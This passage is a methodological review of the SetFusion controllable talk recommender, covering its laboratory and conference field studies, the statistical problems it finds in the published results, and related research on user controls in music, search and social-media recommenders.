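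These results don't show who gains most from control. That would require testing whether the difference between SetFusion and the static list was larger for some people than for others, but the regression code in the dissertation estimates each characteristic's effect on the answers separately from the interface's effect. For example, native speakers reported better understanding across both interfaces, but this doesn't show whether SetFusion helped them more or less than it helped everyone else.

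The number of tests is another reason for caution. The first set of regressions covered 25 outcomes with about a dozen possible influences each, or nearly 300 tests on 40 people. If none of the effects were real, about 14 would still have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. The article reports 27 and mentions no correction for the number of tests. Dividing the threshold by 18, the number of outcomes that compare the two interfaces, lowers it to about 0.003. The gain in understanding easily meets this stricter threshold, but the gain in mean average precision, with a p-value of 0.016, does not. The findings on trust, language and gender have p-values between 0.003 and 0.038, and are best treated as ideas for a larger study.

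### Later controlled studies

A larger experiment avoided the order effect by giving each person only one interface. In *Effects of Personal Characteristics on Music Recommender Systems* (2018), Jin, Tintarev and Verbert recruited 240 people online and divided them among eight versions of a music recommender built on Spotify. The versions covered every combination of three controls, from none to all three. One control let people remove or reorder the recommended songs. Another let them choose which of their favourite artists, tracks and genres the system started from, and the third let them set the weights of those inputs, much like SetFusion's sliders. All versions had the same screen, with unavailable controls greyed out.

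Weight control on its own increased cognitive load, the mental effort people reported, and was associated with lower acceptance of the songs. Combining it with a choice of starting points led to higher acceptance and less effort than either control alone. People with all three controls accepted the most songs, without a significant increase in effort. Jin and colleagues also say that acceptance was lowest with no controls, which is hard to reconcile with the negative effects of single controls in their own model. The results suggest that a control's value can depend on which other controls accompany it, so a test of SetFusion's whole interface reveals little about the sliders alone.

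Participants who knew more about music tended to have a higher opinion of the recommendations, which in turn was linked to higher acceptance. Visual memory had no detectable effect. Jin and colleagues also asked about trust in recommenders but dropped it from the analysis because the questions did not measure it consistently enough.

Brusilovsky and Trattner later helped bring user-controlled blending to document search. *A Roadmap to User-Controllable Social Exploratory Search* (di Sciascio, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2018) describes a search tool with sliders for three sources: the text of the documents, tags from earlier users, and the bookmarks of users with similar interests. Coloured bars show how much each source contributes to a document's score. In the user study, when people actively used all the controls, the tool gave more accurate results and left them more satisfied than one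 that ranked by text alone.

That condition matters because people who try every control may already be more motivated or better at searching. The tool also had two more sources than the system it was compared with, so the extra information may explain part of the gain. SetFusion's experiment was better in this respect because its static list also used all three sources.

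## What happened at real conferences

Parra paid his laboratory participants to use the interfaces, but conference attendees could ignore them, and many did. At CSCW, attendees who got SetFusion clicked more than those who got the static list, but they did not bookmark more talks. The later trials at Hypertext and UMAP had no static list, so they show how people used SetFusion but not whether a simpler page would have worked as well for them.

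| | CSCW, static list | CSCW, SetFusion | Hypertext, SetFusion | UMAP, SetFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees who could use it | 77 | 84 | 51 | 95 |
| Attendees who did | 15 (19%) | 22 (26%) | 27 (53%) | 50 (53%) |
| People who bookmarked talks with it | 8 | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| Bookmarks they made with it | 32 | 28 | 24 | 103 |
| People who came back to it | 2 | 7 | not reported | 14 |
| Average time in minutes | 3.2 | 4.4 | not reported | 5.9 |

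### SetFusion against the static list at CSCW

When attendees logged in to Conference Navigator, the site randomly assigned them to one of the two interfaces and showed them an advertisement for it. Before seeing any recommendations, those who clicked had to pick favourite authors from a list of the 100 most cited, and could then pick favourite papers by those authors.

Slightly more people completed these steps and reached SetFusion than reached the static list, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Parra Santander calculated that detecting such a small difference would take 613 people, though the standard formula gives 613 per group. The difference is also weak evidence about the interface, because people decided whether to click before seeing it, and the two advertisements differed.

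The clearest differences were in activity. SetFusion's users averaged 22.8 clicks and other actions, against 8.9 for the static list (p = 0.022). But SetFusion's users could also move sliders, press an update button, hover over circles and click on areas of the diagram, none of which the list offered. A user who wants more talks on her own subject may move three sliders and press the button, which adds four actions before she has looked at a talk. A confused user who tries everything adds even more.

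The number of talks explored has a similar problem. SetFusion's users explored 16.8 talks on average and the list's users 7.3 (p = 0.045), but a talk counted as explored if a user opened its abstract or hovered over its circle in the diagram, which only SetFusion had. Moving the mouse across the diagram could count as exploring several talks, while reading the titles in the static list counted as exploring none. Without hovering, the averages were 10.7 and 7.3 (p = 0.577). The significant result therefore depends on hovering, though with so few people, a real difference could have gone undetected.

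Bookmarks are a better sign of interest, and they show no advantage for SetFusion. Six of its 22 users bookmarked anything, compared with 8 of the 15 who used the list. Among everyone assigned to each interface, the shares were 7% and 10%. These differences could be due to chance. The dissertation's final chapter still lists bookmarks among the significant gains, although its own test found no reliable difference in the average per person who bookmarked, which was 4.67 with SetFusion and 4.0 with the list (p = 0.69).

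A few other results favor SetFusion. A larger share of its users came back, and they gave talks an average rating of 3.73 out of 5, against 3.34 with the list, though only three people rated any talks with the list. People also seem to have used the sliders deliberately. When they moved the text similarity slider, they set it above 0.5 80% of the time, compared with only 22% for the slider for highly cited authors.

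Eleven SetFusion users and six users of the list answered a survey after the conference. The two groups differed significantly on one of the eleven questions that both answered. SetFusion users agreed less that a conference website does not need talk recommendations (2.36 against 3.5 out of 5). If the answers to the questions were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference about 43% of the time. Satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.18 for SetFusion and 3.0 for the list.

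SetFusion's users gave an average rating of 3.64 for feeling in control when combining the methods with the sliders. The statement that control over the methods increased their trust in the list averaged only 3.18, barely above neutral, as did a similar statement about the diagram. As in the laboratory, there are no answers from users of the static list for comparison. *A field study of a visual controllable talk recommender* (2013), the first report of the trial, describes it as preliminary.

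### Ratings that changed nothing

At CSCW, people could rate talks as well as bookmark them. SetFusion's users made 130 ratings and only 28 bookmarks. Nearly half the ratings came from three people who rated all 20 talks on the screen, pressed "Update Recommendation List" and then left the page. The system did not use ratings when it updated the list.

Parra Santander concludes that they lost interest because the system disregarded their preferences, which fits the drop in satisfaction that Hijikata and colleagues found when a music recommender ignored feedback. But nobody asked the users why they left, so they may simply have finished. Either way, they could reasonably expect the button to use their ratings. An interface that puts ratings next to a button for updating recommendations should either use the ratings or explain what they are for.

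Parra removed ratings from the laboratory interface and had participants rate talks in a separate task. At Hypertext and UMAP, attendees could rate talks again, and those who did were just as active. Eight people at UMAP made 86 ratings, an average of nearly 11 each, while the 14 who bookmarked talks averaged about 7 bookmarks each. Parra suspects that Hypertext attendees were again rating talks hoping to get better recommendations.

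### More use at UMAP, for several possible reasons

Parra and colleagues present the results from CSCW and UMAP together and conclude that SetFusion improved the user experience. UMAP attendees made 103 bookmarks with it, compared with 28 at CSCW, and were more willing to recommend it to colleagues (4.25 compared with 3.36 out of 5). UMAP had more bookmarks partly because more people used SetFusion there. The share of users who bookmarked anything was almost the same at both conferences (28% and 27%), but those who did made more bookmarks each at UMAP.

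Parra had improved the interface since CSCW, but much else had changed at the same time:

- Preferences: at CSCW, people had to choose authors and papers before they saw any recommendations. At UMAP, SetFusion started from their bookmarks, and several attendees already had some from earlier conferences.
- Feedback: at CSCW, neither ratings nor new bookmarks affected the recommendations. The later version used bookmarks for its text source.
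- Tuning and sources: Parra had tuned the weights and the text source on data from CSCW, and replaced the co-author source with bookmark popularity.
- Promotion and time: people who had attended earlier UMAP or Hypertext conferences got an e-mail about SetFusion, and the UMAP log covers about five weeks. At CSCW, the only promotion was on the website, and the log covers two weeks.
- Audience: UMAP attendees study personalisation, so they were probably more curious than most about a new recommender.

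Any of these could have increased use or satisfaction, and without a static list at UMAP for comparison, their effects cannot be separated from those of the sliders and the diagram. Hypertext attendees used the same revised interface but seem to have been less enthusiastic. The dissertation combines the 12 survey answers from the two conferences and reports an average willingness to recommend of 3.92. If the eight UMAP attendees averaged 4.25, the four from Hypertext averaged about 3.25, slightly below the CSCW average. Four answers are very few, but they do not support the idea that the revised interface made the difference. In their later article, Parra and Brusilovsky acknowledge that the field studies had too few people to test specific hypotheses.

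Even at UMAP, most people chose their talks elsewhere on the website, and 14% of the 731 bookmarks came from SetFusion. (One table in the dissertation gives the total as 371, but the percentage fits only 731.) At Hypertext the share was 8%, all from three people. Many Hypertext attendees had no earlier bookmarks, so the text source, the only personalised one, could not recommend anything to them until they had bookmarked some talks.

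### Why almost nobody filtered with the diagram

In the laboratory, people made 28% of their bookmarks after filtering the list with the Venn diagram. Only one person filtered this way at Hypertext and one at UMAP.

People did notice the diagram, and at Hypertext seven of them hovered over its circles. Verbert and colleagues found that 48% of explorations at UMAP were of overlaps, but most of these were probably hovers, since only one person there clicked on an area. This makes the finding less impressive than it first seems, because a mouse moving across the diagram easily passes over circles in the middle without the user deliberately choosing an overlap, as they would by clicking.

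Parra Santander blames the lack of training, since attendees did not get the short introduction to the interface that laboratory participants got. The areas of the diagram are also white spaces that do not look like buttons. One attendee wrote that he had trouble matching the talks in the diagram with those in the list. Filtering might have solved his problem, but he had never clicked on an area.

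The survey answers give some support to this explanation:

| Average agreement, out of 5 | CSCW (11 answers) | Hypertext and UMAP (12 answers) | Laboratory (40 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I became familiar with the interface quickly | 4.09 | 3.67 | 4.45 |
| Overall, I am satisfied | 3.18 | 3.67 | 4.28 |
| I understood why the talks were recommended | 3.45 | 3.58 | 4.05 |
| I felt in control when using the sliders | 3.64 | 4.00 | 4.03 |
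| Controlling the methods increases my trust | 3.18 | 3.42 | 3.95 |
| Using the diagram increases my trust | 3.18 | 3.50 | 3.83 |

Attendees at Hypertext and UMAP found the interface significantly harder to get used to than laboratory participants did (p = 0.007) and were less satisfied with it (p = 0.008). They also agreed less strongly that the diagram helped them identify which methods had recommended a talk (p = 0.019). Both groups felt almost the same degree of control. However, only 12 of the 77 people who opened SetFusion at the two conferences answered these questions, and they may have been more interested in it than the rest.

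Training cannot be the whole explanation. CSCW attendees also used SetFusion without supervision, and they averaged 4.09 for familiarity, though with so few answers the difference from 3.67 may be chance. Laboratory participants also had a reason to explore every tool, because they had to find at least 15 talks, while someone just glancing at the top of a list has little need to filter it. Laboratory participants opened about 17 abstracts each. At UMAP, only five people opened any in SetFusion, and they averaged four each.

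Parra Santander recommends a substantial training period before introducing unfamiliar visual tools. That seems unrealistic for people who spent an average of six minutes on the page. It would be easier to make the areas look clickable, for example by highlighting each one on mouseover with a label such as "Show these 12 talks". Comparing that version with the original at a conference would show how much of the problem was people not realizing they could click.

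### Redoing the slider comparison

The dissertation reports that about the same proportion of people used the sliders in the laboratory and at UMAP. It compares 30 of 40 laboratory participants (75%) with 11 of 27 people at UMAP (41%) and finds no significant difference (chi-square = 1.45, p = 0.22). That is surprising for such a large gap, and a recalculation suggests that the result comes from a mistake in entering the numbers.

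A chi-square test here requires the number of people in each group who used the sliders and the number who did not, which were 30 and 10 in the laboratory and 11 and 16 at UMAP. The published result is very close to what the test gives if the group totals, 40 and 27, replace the numbers who did not use the sliders. All the results below include the usual correction for small tables.

| Numbers entered | Laboratory: used, did not | UMAP: used, did not | Chi-square | p |
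|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals in place of non-users | 30, 40 | 11, 27 | 1.48 | 0.22 |
| Correct non-users | 30, 10 | 11, 16 | 6.6 | 0.01 |
| All 50 UMAP visitors | 30, 10 | 11, 39 | 23.1 | below 0.001 |

With the correct numbers, slider use was significantly lower at UMAP. The group of 27 is also doubtful, because 50 people visited SetFusion at UMAP and 27 visited it at Hypertext. Of the 50 UMAP visitors, only 22% used the sliders, so the laboratory figure of 75% is a poor forecast of use on a live website. The two percentages do not measure the sliders' appeal under equal conditions, however, because some of the other 39 visitors may have left almost at once, which laboratory participants could not do.

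The same mistake appears in a test of the share of bookmarks people made after using the sliders, which was 58% in the laboratory and 32% at UMAP. Entering the totals as non-users reproduces the published chi-square of 7.77, but the correct value is about 23.8. Here the correction strengthens the published conclusion that the share was lower at UMAP.

It does change the likely explanation, though. Parra Santander suggests that attendees either found the starting list good enough or tried the sliders and saw no improvement. If most visitors never used the sliders, the second explanation can't apply to them. The starting list may have satisfied these people, but they may also have been in a hurry or not understood what the sliders would do.

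### How many people use such controls on large services?

There seem to be no reliable public figures from 2025 or 2026 for the share of users who adjust their recommendations on any large service. Instagram appears to think its controls are too easy to miss. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, reports that the company is looking for ways to make more people aware of "Your Algorithm", its panel for choosing topics. Its ideas include letting users drag down the home screen to open the panel, and putting topic controls between videos.

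Hidden controls can work well for the people who find them. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) had automated TikTok accounts watch videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied those accounts' viewing histories to new accounts. Some of the copies marked videos on the topic as "Not Interested", while others just skipped them. Both methods reduced the number of these videos, and marking usually worked better. But the "Not Interested" option only appears when users open the share menu or press and hold on a video, much as SetFusion's users had to discover that they could click on the white areas. When accounts stopped marking or skipping and watched the topic again, it often came back to dominate their feeds.

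Kaplan and colleagues say that few people use controls of this kind, but they rely on studies from 2021 and 2022. Their own accounts were automated, so they could not measure how many real users find the option.

People who rarely use buttons and sliders may still want to steer their recommendations, and may do so in ways that a log of clicks on those controls would not record. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), people described deliberately spending more or less time on a post to influence what came next, and 12 had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them.

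People may also be more willing to choose a recommender once than to keep adjusting it. The social network Bluesky lets users add feeds built by outsiders, including one that recommends posts about academic papers. According to *Paper Skygest* (2026), this feed averaged 1,029 different visitors a day and 1,614 a week up to September 2025, so a typical weekly visitor opened it on four or five days. These visitors chose the feed, and the numbers don't measure what share of Bluesky's researchers they represent.
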